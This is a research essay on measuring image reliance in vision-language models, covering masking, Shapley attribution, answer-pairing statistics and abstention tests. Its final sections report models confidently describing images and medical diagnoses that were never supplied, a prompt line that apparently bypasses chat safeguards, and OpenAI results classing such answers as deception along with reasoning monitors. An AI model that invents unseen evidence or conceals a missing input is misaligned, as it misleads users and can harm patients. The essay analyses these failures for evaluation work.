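In a test of visual reliance, this correction could remove the effect the tester wants to measure. If a mask hides the tumour, the model should change its answer, but the training treats that change as an error. A tester could avoid this by fitting the correction only to control masks and applying it to masks over the relevant region. In its simplest form, with only the shifts b, this is much the same as subtracting the control mask's effect from the relevant mask's effect.

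### Signs of the same problem in vision-language models

Nobody has run remove and retrain on a large vision-language model in the studies discussed here, so the evidence is less direct. Some of it comes from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of different ways of removing visual information, which used the same questions throughout:

| Model | Original (%) | Colour removed (%) | Strongest blur (%) | No image (%) |
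|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 61.1 | 37.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 63.7 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did 3.7 points worse with a heavily blurred picture than with no picture. Lost evidence doesn't explain the gap, because a blurred picture contains at least as much evidence as a missing one. The model may have misread the blurred shapes or declined to answer more often. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in such a large sample, but the blur results came from an earlier run, so a difference in set-up might have contributed.

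*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested LLaVA on 2,017 school science questions with pictures, removing the pictures from a rising share of the questions. In place of each missing picture, LLaVA received either nothing beyond the question's text or image features predicted by an added module called LIM. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly with the predicted features, and the model was much less overconfident than with text alone.

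The predicted features can't contain evidence from a picture that has been removed. If they still help, some of the model's apparent reliance on the picture may be reliance on having an input of the usual form. But the module that predicts them was also trained, so it may contribute some knowledge of its own.

The choice of fill doesn't always change the overall result. Zhang found that the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were insensitive to masking was nearly the same with a solid patch as with blur. But the insensitive answers may be to different questions in each case, so a tester should compare the fills question by question.

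### Empty and unrelated images

The same choice arises when the tester replaces the whole picture. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on words such as "mine" and "yours". The picture shows a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with objects on it. The model plays one of the children and chooses among four sentences, such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours", so chance level is 25%. The prompt states who is speaking, who is looking at an object and who owns it, so the model can work out the answer from the text alone.

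| Model | No image (%) | Empty image (%) | Unrelated image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 63.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.7 | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1 | 42.2 | 48.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 34.4 | 27.3 | 21.1 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.0 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3 | 7.0 | 31.2 |

GPT-4o seems to depend very little on the picture when tested without one, but heavily when tested with an unrelated one. Ovis2-8B answers nearly half of the questions without an image and none with an empty one. The order of the conditions also varies by model, since Llama-4-Scout did best with the unrelated image.

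Some of these differences are probably noise. The scores are consistent with 128 trials per condition, which would give each score a sampling error of about four points. The seven-point gap between GPT-4o's first two scores could then easily be chance, as could the nine-point gap between Llama-4-Scout's first and last. GPT-4o's fall to 26.6% is far too large to be chance.

Dong and colleagues conclude from the declines that visual information contributes to the models' performance. The declines with the unrelated image are weak evidence for this, because that image adds false information as well as removing the true scene. GPT-4o may have guessed or objected because the table and the children weren't in the image. A score of 0% on a four-option test can't come from random guessing, so some of the models must have stopped giving an acceptable answer or consistently chosen wrong ones. A tester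 should count such replies separately and try several unrelated images in case one is unusually misleading.

### When hiding part of the picture raises accuracy

Zhou and colleagues took their three-legged ostrich from *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on altered pictures of familiar things. Another picture shows an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Most of the questions ask the model to count something. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 17.05% accuracy, and in 75.70% of cases they gave the answer that was correct for the familiar version.

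Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, with gains ranging from 12.29 points for o4-mini to 25.95 for Sonnet-3.7. The share of expected answers fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues infer that the background leads the models to recognise the familiar subject and give the familiar count.

That is plausible, but other errors also increased, from about 7% to 27% of answers. The rise in correct answers therefore accounts for only about half of the fall in expected answers. Without the background, the models relied less on the familiar count but still often counted wrongly.

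The edits also changed more than the background. The researchers used a segmentation tool to cut out animals and logos, sometimes cropped the images too, and redrew flags and boards with code. Some of the redrawn images look substantially different from the originals. The gain may partly come from a larger or simpler picture, though the researchers found elsewhere that image resolution made little difference, which counts against size as the main cause. A more direct test would put the same cut-out object on an unrelated background of the original size.

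The result also matters for control masks, because a patch over the background may be a poor control even though it covers none of the stripes that the model has to count. If the background encourages the wrong answer, covering it will change many answers, and the tester will underestimate the effect of covering the logo.

### Redrawing the scene without one element

If software generated the picture, the tester can regenerate the picture without one element. This leaves no patch, outline or blurred remnant. The result is also the kind of picture the generator might have produced anyway, so it shouldn't be any more unusual as an input to the model than the original.

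Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-VL-4B with images redrawn to leave out one element in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a student project at ETH Zurich. Their program draws two to five coloured shapes on a plain canvas, sometimes with an arrow between them. Half of the 5,424 images are redrawn versions with one randomly chosen shape or relation missing.

| Question about | Original scenes (%) | Redrawn scenes (%) | Change (points) |
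|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shapes | 96.7 | 74.1 | −22.6 |
| Direction of an arrow | 92.1 | 76.4 | −15.7 |
| Presence of a colour | 96.8 | 97.4 | +0.6 |
| Relative position of two shapes | 61.8 | 64.5 | +2.7 |

Geetha and colleagues attribute the large drops in score to the unfamiliarity of the redrawn scenes. This is hard to accept, because a scene reduced from four shapes to three looks like any other scene with three shapes. Only scenes reduced to a single shape would be unfamiliar, since the originals always had at least two. The scoring may be responsible instead. If the answer key for a redrawn scene still includes the missing shape, which the paper doesn't make clear, the model loses marks when it correctly counts the shapes that remain.

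They also take the small rise on position questions as a strong sign that the model doesn't use the picture to answer them. But the program chose the missing element without regard to the question, so the two shapes in the question were often still there. When it chose a relation with no arrow, it removed nothing visible. A better test would remove an element the question depends on and update the answer key.

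Scenes that allow this kind of clean removal are much less realistic than photographs. Flat shapes on a plain canvas lack the shadows, textures and familiar settings that let a model guess what a photograph shows. A model that does well on such scenes may still guess the colour of a hidden bus in a photograph from the street around it. More realistic 3D scenes would reduce the problem, and the software could redraw shadows and reflections too, but someone would have to build the scenes.

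A tester can sometimes make a clue useless without hiding anything. In the "mine" and "yours" pictures, a green square marks the object that one of the children is looking at. In one test, Dong and colleagues drew green squares around all the objects, so the squares no longer showed which one the child was looking at.

### A worked design for one question

Suppose a photograph shows a green bus on a busy street, and the question is "What colour is the bus?" A tester who wants to know whether the model gets the answer from the bus could proceed as follows:

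1. Record the probability that the model gives to "green" with the original photograph and with no image. If the second is already high, choose a bus of a less predictable colour.
2. Draw four rectangles, each containing the last. They cover a quarter of the bus, half of it, all of it, and all of it plus a margin for mirrors and reflections.
3. Place rectangles of the same four sizes over a part of the street that shows no trace of the bus and is about as far from the centre of the picture.
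4. Fill each rectangle in three ways, with the picture's average colour, with strong blur, and with inpainted street. This gives 24 altered pictures.
5. Show the altered pictures to people who haven't seen the original, and ask them the same question with "I can't tell" as a possible answer.
6. Run the model on every picture and record the probability of "green" and the answer it gives.

Testing at increasing sizes shows when the answer changes and whether it stays changed. At Zhou and colleagues' strongest blur, an average of 49.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers across the benchmarks matched the originals, but only 32.2% had also stayed the same at every weaker level. The other 17% had changed and then changed back. A tester who used only the strongest blur would have counted those answers as never having changed.

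Each person should see only one version of a photograph, because anyone who has seen the green bus will remember it. With five people per picture, one question would need 120 people, but the same 120 could check 24 questions if each saw one version of each photograph.

The results for the largest rectangle might look like this, with invented figures and a probability of 0.90 for "green" on the original photograph:

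| Fill | Bus covered | Street covered | Difference | People who still say "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 of 5 |
| Blur | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 5 of 5 |
| Inpainted street | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 |

The blurred bus is still visibly green, so blur is the wrong fill for a question about colour. Without the people, the blur result would look like evidence that the model ignores the bus. The patch of average colour hides the answer, but it also lowers the probability by 0.20 when it covers only street, because the picture is unfamiliar. The inpainted street has almost no such effect.

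Both fills that hide the colour show that the answer depends on the bus. They produce different estimates of how much, probably because they give the model different evidence. A patch suggests that something is hidden, and the model can still guess its colour. The inpainted picture shows a street with no bus, so the right reply is that there is no bus. The tester should report the two differences separately and decide before the test which replies to accept for each fill.

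## How can the contributions of image and text be separated?

The image gain is accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. This single number can't separate the contributions of image and text, because the two can carry the same information about the answer, different information, or information that is useful only in combination.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use a standard way of naming these parts. Write V for the image, T for the text and Y for the answer. R is the redundant information that either input provides, U(V) and U(T) are what only one of them provides, and S is the synergistic information that requires both. Then

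I(V; Y) = R + U(V)

I(T; Y) = R + U(T)

I(V, T; Y) = R + U(V) + U(T) + S.

The loss from removing the image is the third quantity minus the second, which is U(V) + S. This difference therefore counts all of the synergy and none of the redundancy as the image's contribution. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights the state. Someone who sees only the map and the four answer options can pick Cheyenne, and so can someone who sees only the question. Removing the image loses nothing here, although the image was enough to find the answer.

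The three equations have four unknowns, so even perfect measurements of the left-hand sides wouldn't determine the four parts without a definition of redundancy.

### Four conditions and a Shapley split

A tester learns more by running the same questions under four conditions. These accuracies are invented:

| Condition | Image | Question | Answer options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
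| Text only | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| Image only | Yes | No | Yes | 0.30 |
| Neither | No | No | Yes | 0.25 |

The image and the question together raise accuracy by 0.50. How much of this the image contributes depends on when it arrives. Added first, it raises accuracy from 0.25 to 0.30, and added after the question, from 0.50 to 0.75. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, averages over all the orders in which the players could join:

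image = ½ [(0.30 − 0.25) + (0.75 − 0.50)] = 0.15

text = ½ [(0.50 − 0.25) + (0.75 − 0.30)] = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.50, the total gain. Removing only the image would have credited the image with 0.25, and removing only the question would have credited the text with 0.45, for a sum of 0.70. The excess is the interaction, 0.75 − 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.20, the part of the gain that appears only when both inputs are present. Each removal counts the whole interaction, while the Shapley value gives half of it to each input. This equal split is a convention that does not follow from the data.

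| Figure for the image | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | How much accuracy does the model lose if the image goes missing? |
| 0.05 | How much does the image help a model that hasn't seen the question? |
| 0.15 | What is the image's share of the credit if the joint part is split equally? |

Someone deploying the model probably wants the first figure. The third is more useful for comparing inputs, especially when they overlap. If text alone and image alone each gave a score of 0.70, removing either would lower the combined score by only 0.05, but each would have a Shapley share of 0.25.

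The text's 0.35 includes credit for setting the task as well as for hinting at the answer, because the model doesn't know what to look for without the question. It is therefore not a measure of language priors. Both shares also depend on the baseline. Answer options can leak information, as the options-only control showed, and if the model scored 0.35 with neither input, both shares would fall by 0.05.

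The same rule works for more than two inputs. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) applied it to video, audio and text, dividing accuracy among them and using corrupted inputs instead of missing ones. Text had the largest value for all ten models. Audio had a negative value for seven of them, meaning clean audio lowered accuracy on average compared with corrupted audio. Percentage shares don't make sense when a value is negative.

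### Re-pairing images and questions

An older approach avoids incomplete inputs by giving the model the wrong image. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, took each question's image from another question chosen at random and measured the drop:

perceptual score = accuracy with the right images − average accuracy with shuffled images.

The drop in a model's accuracy when the images are shuffled gives a score for the image. To compare models, researchers divide this drop by each model's normal accuracy. To compare tasks, they divide it by the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Shuffling the questions instead gives a score for the text.

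LXMERT, a leading model of the time, scored 68.97% on VQA v2. Its accuracy fell to 36.46% with shuffled images and to 27.41% with shuffled questions. The two drops add up to 74 points, more than its original accuracy, so this score also counts the interaction between image and text twice.

Gat and colleagues report that newer, more accurate models tended to use images less than their predecessors. Their VQA-CP figures support this. CSS was the most accurate of the three models, at 57.89%, but lost only 37% of its accuracy when the images were shuffled, compared with 45–48% for the others. On yes/no questions, its accuracy fell by 0.6 points from 83.1%. The VQA v2 figures don't support the claim, because LXMERT was the most accurate of the four models and had the largest drop.

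The reason was CSS's training data, which includes extra examples with masked objects or words and new answers. These examples happened to even out the "yes" and "no" answers. For questions beginning with "has", "yes" was never right in the original training set but usually right in the test. Gat and colleagues gave an older model, LMH, the new balance of answers without changing any image or question. Its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, almost matching that of CSS. So most of the apparent progress came from changed priors, which accuracy alone had not shown.

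A shuffled image adds false evidence, as any unrelated image does. *SHAPE* (2022) also notes that the score partly measures how strongly images and questions are correlated in the dataset. Replacement images from questions with the same answer can also have the opposite effect to those from questions with a different answer, and these effects cancel out in the average.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, went further and tried every pairing, in order to isolate the interaction:

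1. Run the model on every text with every image, and record its score for each possible answer.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add its two averages and subtract the overall average. The answer with the highest total is the new prediction.

This is EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection. It is the closest approximation to the model in which the image and the text each add a fixed amount to the scores, whatever the other one is. (One equation in the paper adds the overall average, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it.)

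Suppose the texts are "Is this a cat?" and "Is this a dog?", and the images show a cat and a dog. A perfect model gives "yes" a score of +1 for the two matching pairs and −1 for the other two. Because the correct answer depends entirely on the interaction between image and text, every average is zero, and EMAP can't distinguish the matching pairs from the others.

LXMERT's accuracy under EMAP fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another balanced set of questions. EMAP was also applied to seven tasks that had not been balanced, most of which involved classifying social media posts with pictures. On six of them, the best model lost essentially no performance. Some of these models had clearly beaten a simple additive model, but EMAP showed that the improvement did not come from interactions between image and text.

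A model can show no drop in performance under EMAP and still depend heavily on the image, because an additive model can use the image too. However, an additive model can't use the question to determine which part of the image matters, and doing so is most of the task in visual question answering.

EMAP is hard to apply to current models. A set of 500 questions requires 250,000 runs, and the method only works if every question has the same possible answers. Yes/no questions meet this requirement, but in a multiple-choice benchmark "B" stands for a different answer in each question, so averaging the score for "B" across questions is meaningless.

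### Shares for tokens and patches

Parcalabescu and Frank's *MM-SHAP* (2022) applies Shapley values inside the inputs. Each text token and each image patch is a player, and the quantity to divide is the model's output score. The text's share is

T-SHAP = Σ|φ(text)| / (Σ|φ(text)| + Σ|φ(image)|),

where φ is the Shapley value of one token or patch, and the image's share, V-SHAP, is the rest. The number of combinations doubles with every added player, so testers work from a sample. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which uses a similar method for questions about videos, sampled 5,000 combinations.

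MM-SHAP's formula ignores the sign of each contribution. Suppose two image patches contribute +0.3 and −0.3, and the text tokens contribute +0.2 and +0.1. The image's net contribution is zero, but its share is 0.6 out of 0.9, or 67%. Like the Visual Sensitivity Index, MM-SHAP therefore measures how much an input changes the output, not whether it helps.

A balanced split between image and text is no evidence of ability, as early results for the model ALBEF show. ALBEF came in versions trained for different tasks. On VALSE, which tests whether models can tell correct captions from subtly wrong ones, the version trained to answer questions had an average text share of 62.4%, and the version trained to locate described objects had 56.0%. But the question-answering version rejected correct captions too, so it failed the task completely. The share can still help with debugging by showing what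 a failing model responds to.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) returns to two players, the whole image and the whole text. It replaces the tokens of one or both with padding and measures the fall, D, in the log-probability of the output that the model generated. The image's Shapley value is then

φ(image) = ½ [D(image) + D(both) − D(text)].

The method uses the result to rank image tokens and words in a single list. It scores the model's own output, so the image gets credit even when it helps produce a wrong answer. The scores are therefore suitable for explaining an answer, but not for measuring how much the image adds to accuracy.

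The shares also depend on the test's format. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, adding answer options beyond the usual four or five increased the video's contribution. Models could also achieve high accuracy without the question.

### Sorting individual questions

An average interaction of 0.20 could mean that a fifth of a benchmark's questions need both inputs, or that a third do and redundant questions cancel part of the effect. To distinguish these cases, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues examined questions one at a time. They took 1,000 questions each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench, all of which people could answer correctly when given the full input. Five people then tried each question with only the image and the options, and five with only the text and the options. If at least three of the five answered correctly, that input counted as sufficient.

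| Sufficient on its own | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Either input | Redundant | The capital of Wyoming, with a map |
| Image | Visual-dominant | What kind of shoes a man is wearing |
| Text | Textual-dominant | The colour of a sidewalk (grey) |
| Neither input | Synergistic | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch |

Their method, SRCoD, tries to recover these labels without people. It fits a statistical model to the answers of 14 vision-language models under the four conditions, and combines this with a separate estimate of R, U(V), U(T) and S for each question. From the fitted probabilities of a right answer, it calculates four scores:

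redundant = min(p(V), p(T)) − p(neither)

visual = p(V) − max(p(T), p(neither))

textual = p(T) − max(p(V), p(neither))

synergistic = p(both) − max(p(V), p(T))

Each question gets the label with the highest score. If the four invented accuracies above were for one question, the scores would be 0.05, −0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, and the label would be "synergistic" by a small margin.

SRCoD agreed with the human labels on 61.3% of questions, compared with 41.5% for the raw differences in accuracy and 25% for labels picked at random. The raw differences probably do badly because, with only 14 models, the accuracy on one question has a sampling error of up to 13 points in each condition. As a further check, SRCoD was fitted without one family of models. On questions that SRCoD had labelled synergistic, that family scored 11 to 23 points higher with both inputs than with the better single one.

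The human labels are noisy. If five people guess independently among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, this rises to 50%. Some ScienceQA questions have only two, such as whether a kite is "colorful" or "sticky". A two-option question that truly needs both inputs would get the label "synergistic" only a quarter of the time if people guessed. The labels also describe what people can do, and a model may know more facts than people or read charts less well. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues accept that weak models distort the result. For example, models that can't read diagrams of molecules may make a question look more synergistic than it is.

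### Sending the visual evidence as text

All these methods treat the image as one input, but its content can also be given to the model in words. In the blog post *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced images with short captions written by the model InternVL3-14B. They tested eight open models on nine benchmarks. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the captions as with the images.

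On MMMU, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored 45.3% with the images. The ratios that Fu and colleagues report imply about 48% without them and 57% with captions. An ordinary no-image test would suggest that the images contain nothing useful to this model. The captions suggest that they do, and that the model has trouble getting it from the pixels. (The captions may also include some of the captioning model's own knowledge, so this isn't certain.)

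The Vision-Stripping Test, from the anonymous conference submission *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026), more systematically varies how information about the image reaches the answer. Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, always gives the final answer. The question, options and scoring stay the same, and only the written evidence about the image changes.

| Evidence given with the question | MMMU-Pro, ten options (%) | ChartQA (%) | OCR-BenchV2 (score) |
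|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1 | 6 |
| Plain text read from the image | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Text with layout, tables and formulas | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| General caption | 40 | 21 | 34.5 |
| Caption written with the question in view | 42 | 29 | 50 |
| Up to three rounds of tools and captions | 47 | 33 | 52.5 |

Given the words in a chart without their positions, the language model answered no ChartQA questions correctly. Adding the structure raised its accuracy to 15%. On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, it reached two thirds of its best score with no evidence from the image.

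The submission also credits each question to the first route in the list that answers it correctly, so the credit depends on the order of the list. A question that both the table reader and the caption could answer is credited to the table reader, whereas a Shapley value would average the credit over the possible orders.

Later routes also benefit from luck, because they get another try at every question the earlier ones missed. On the ten-option MMMU-Pro, the routes before the last one missed 31% of the questions. The last route correctly answered some of these, amounting to 6% of all questions, while random guessing would have added about 3%. The submission says that language ability can't explain these late successes, since every route uses the same language model to answer, but repeated attempts could explain part of them.

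### Answers gained and lost

The same results show why a tester should compare answers question by question. Adding plain text raised accuracy on MMMU-Pro only from 31% to 32% because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The language model answered 9% of the questions correctly only when it had the text, so it must have got another 8% wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

The table sets this beside two invented models, each of which scores 60% on 200 questions both with and without the image.

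| Comparison | Right both times | Gained | Lost | Wrong both times | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, image added | 118 | 2 | 2 | 78 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| Model D, image added | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −9 to 9 |
| MMMU-Pro, plain text added (per 100) | 23 | 9 | 8 | 60 | 1 | −7 to 9 |

C and D both have an image gain of zero. The image hardly affects whether C is right, but it changes D's result on 80 questions, 40 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. D may be using the images but misreading some of them. It may also be answering partly at random, which repeating one condition would reveal. The table doesn't show changes from one wrong answer to another, which need a separate count.

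For n questions, with g answers gained and l lost, the difference and its standard error are

difference = (g − l) / n

standard error = √[g + l − (g − l)² / n] / n,

and the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Only the answers that changed contribute to the error. McNemar's test uses the same two counts and asks whether a split as uneven as g to l could easily be chance. When there are very few changes, as with C, an exact version of the test is safer than the formula.

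Pairing can make the interval much narrower. On MMMU, SRCoD correctly labelled 129 questions that the next-best method got wrong, and the reverse was true for 68. The difference is 6.1 points, with a paired interval of about 3.4 to 8.8. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 questions would widen the interval to 1.7 to 10.5.

The method requires the same questions in both conditions. The Vision-Stripping submission says it used identical examples throughout, but its published intervals are inconsistent with this. On MMMU, the intervals match a sample of about 500 questions for the condition with no evidence and about 100 for the last route. On MMMU-Pro, the submission gives a sample of 200 questions, but its intervals match 100. The interval in the table is based on 100 questions. With 200, it would be −5 to 7, which still includes zero.

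Shapley shares need intervals too, and *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) proposes a method for them. For accuracy, a simpler calculation will often do. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and calculate for each question

½ [(image only − neither) + (both − text only)].

The image's share is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. If the share is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.5, then the 95% confidence interval from 400 questions is about 0.10 to 0.20.

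## Does a model say when the image is missing?

Accuracy, image gain and Shapley shares are all calculated from counts of right and wrong answers. Those counts are of little use when someone asks "What colour is the bus?" and the photograph never arrives. The model may reply "red" and be right, but it has described a picture it didn't receive, and the person asking has no way of knowing that. A test of abstention scores whether the model answers without the image, not whether the answer is correct, so a correct guess counts as a failure.

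Models can describe parts of a missing picture correctly by luck. Lan and colleagues asked models to describe pictures from the AMBER benchmark after replacing every picture with a black one. In 95.5% of its descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the original picture. Yet the descriptions also covered 13.4% of the content that annotators had listed for the originals, so a model can score above zero on coverage without seeing the pictures.

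### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built a benchmark called Phantom-0 to measure how often models produce mirages. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to number plates and paintings. The test has three steps:

1. Send the question as text, with no image, no system instructions and no hint that anything is missing.
2. Give the reply to GPT-5, which judges whether it mentions a missing image or shows any uncertainty.
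3. Count the replies that do neither. Their share is the mirage rate.

The recent models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average across the categories. Some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors.

The models often invented very specific details. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro answered that the image showed 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with matching anatomical details. When three models were asked to identify an object in the sky, one said Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon. These disagreements make it unlikely that the models were recalling a particular image that usually accompanies the question.

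The judge checks for a disclaimer but not whether the reply describes an image. A reply that explained in general terms how doctors recognise fractures would therefore count as a mirage. To reduce this risk, Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image" to some questions that a model could take as general, such as what phase the moon is in. The added sentence makes the questions clearer but may also have raised the mirage rate.

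They found such an effect when they repeated the whole test with two sentences of instructions, which called the model a helpful vision-language assistant and told it to base its statements on the visual evidence. Instructions like these are common in evaluations. With them, most models had mirage rates of 90–100%. Telling a model to use the visual evidence implies that there is an image, and the models seem to have answered as if there were one.

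A false statement about attachments had a similar effect. The researchers noticed that models reported a missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of the difference. They infer that the chat products have safeguards that the line disables. The products may instead give the model different instructions, and an outside tester can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, a rate measured through an API doesn't show how often the chat product will fail to report a missing image.

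### Invented diagnoses

To find out what models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, but attached no image. Every prompt stated that there was one image attachment. They used one prompt for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They ran each prompt 200 times with different random seeds, which gave 1,000 replies.

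"Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results. But diseases as a group were much more common than normal findings, and many were serious. The most frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

Asadi and colleagues call this a bias towards pathology. The prompts probably contributed to it, because someone who asks for a "final diagnosis" seems to expect a disease. The model's training data may also contain more discussion of diseased scans than healthy ones, since textbooks and case reports concentrate on disease. Asking "Is this ECG normal?" might produce a different mix. The 200 repetitions measure how much the replies to one prompt vary by chance, but not how much the results depend on its wording.

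The trial also doesn't give a mirage rate. Asadi and colleagues put replies that mentioned the missing image in the same no-diagnosis group as safety refusals and empty replies. The group could be much larger than the number of replies that mentioned the missing image.

A model can also invent a normal result. Given a Phantom-0 prompt to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a report in the usual clinical format that found no acute abnormality. Such a report could lead someone to put off seeing a doctor, whereas an invented melanoma will probably lead to an examination that corrects the mistake. A tester who counts only alarming diagnoses will therefore miss some of the most harmful replies.

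### When an upload fails

In ordinary use, the image may be missing because the upload failed or the user forgot to attach it. A larger system can also lose it. For example, a hospital program might send a scan and a standard prompt to a model, then put the reply into a draft report. If the program loses the scan but still sends the prompt, the model receives a request that refers to an image but contains none. The prompt may even include an automatic attachment count, as in the Gemini trial.

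Asadi and colleagues call this a silent failure because nothing in the output shows that a step went wrong. The next program in the chain receives a fluent report and treats it like any other. A person reading the report can't detect the problem from its style either, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real and absent images.

The easiest safeguard is for the program to check, before sending the request, that it contains an image file, that the file opens and that the picture isn't a single colour. This doesn't rely on the model and would catch most failed uploads. It wouldn't catch a scan of the wrong patient or a photograph too dark to read, so the model still needs to detect when it lacks evidence.

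Asadi and colleagues describe a more elaborate safeguard used in a companion study of heart imaging. A controlling program compares each model's reply with its replies to reworded questions and to the same question without the image. If the image makes no difference, the program treats the reply as suspect. They report that this reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without loss of diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages. The extra runs add computation to each answer, which is easier to justify for a heart scan than for an everyday photograph.

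### Charts removed from CharXiv

OpenAI ran its own missing-image test by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a report on the model's safety, states that 87% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, were classified as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar tasks, removing important content, such as images, from some requests and rewarding the model for saying that it couldn't complete them. The improvement over o3 was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or badly posed. GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. The training seems to have helped much more with missing attachments than with unanswerable questions in general.

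The 9% is also hard to reconcile with Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was among the models with high mirage rates. Asadi and colleagues used different questions, a different judge and several reasoning settings, any of which could explain part of the gap. A low rate on charts doesn't guarantee a low rate on X-rays or number plates.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the test for two newer models, this time with two sets of output rules:

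| Output rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Lenient | 34.1 | 54.0 |

The first card reports the share of responses classified as deceptive, while the second describes its test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. A model that openly guesses could pass the first test and fail the second, so the figures of 9%, 34% and 89% across the two cards should not be read as a steady decline in performance.

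The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is safer because both figures come from the same card. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such a requirement cannot say that the chart is missing, and OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Thinking prioritized the format.

The figures partly support this explanation. Relaxing the rules lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 35 points, so the format clearly affects that model. But under the lenient rules its rate was still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, compared with 54 points higher under the strict rules. Abstention was also possible under the strict rules, since GPT-5.1 abstained about two thirds of the time under both sets.

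In another test in the same card, a web-browsing tool returned only errors, and the two models had nearly equal rates of 9.4% and 9.1%. GPT-5.2 therefore hadn't become worse at admitting every kind of failure.

### Is it deception?

OpenAI lists these results under "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Whether an answer fits this definition depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose that the question is how many bars a chart has, the chart is missing, and the model answers "7". These invented examples show three ways in which it might get there:

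| The model's reasoning | Best description of the answer |
|---|---|
| "There is no chart. I'll say 7 and hope that it's right." | Deception |
| "The chart has seven bars." | A mirage |
| "There is no chart, but the instructions allow only an integer." | Obedience to a format that has no place for the truth |

In the second case the answer agrees with the reasoning, so it is false but not deceptive under OpenAI's definition. The third case is borderline because the model conceals what it knows, but the user's instructions left it no permitted way to reveal it. A test that only records whether the model attempts an answer gives all three cases the same score. "Failure to abstain" would be a more accurate name for what the GPT-5.2 figures measure, and OpenAI also describes the model as more willing to "hallucinate" answers.

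The distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. Training against deception might help in the first case, but a model that mistakes an imagined chart for a real one isn't being deceptive. OpenAI used automatic monitors to read its models' reasoning and estimated that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real use, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But a monitor that looks for a mismatch between reasoning and answer would catch the first case and could easily miss the second.

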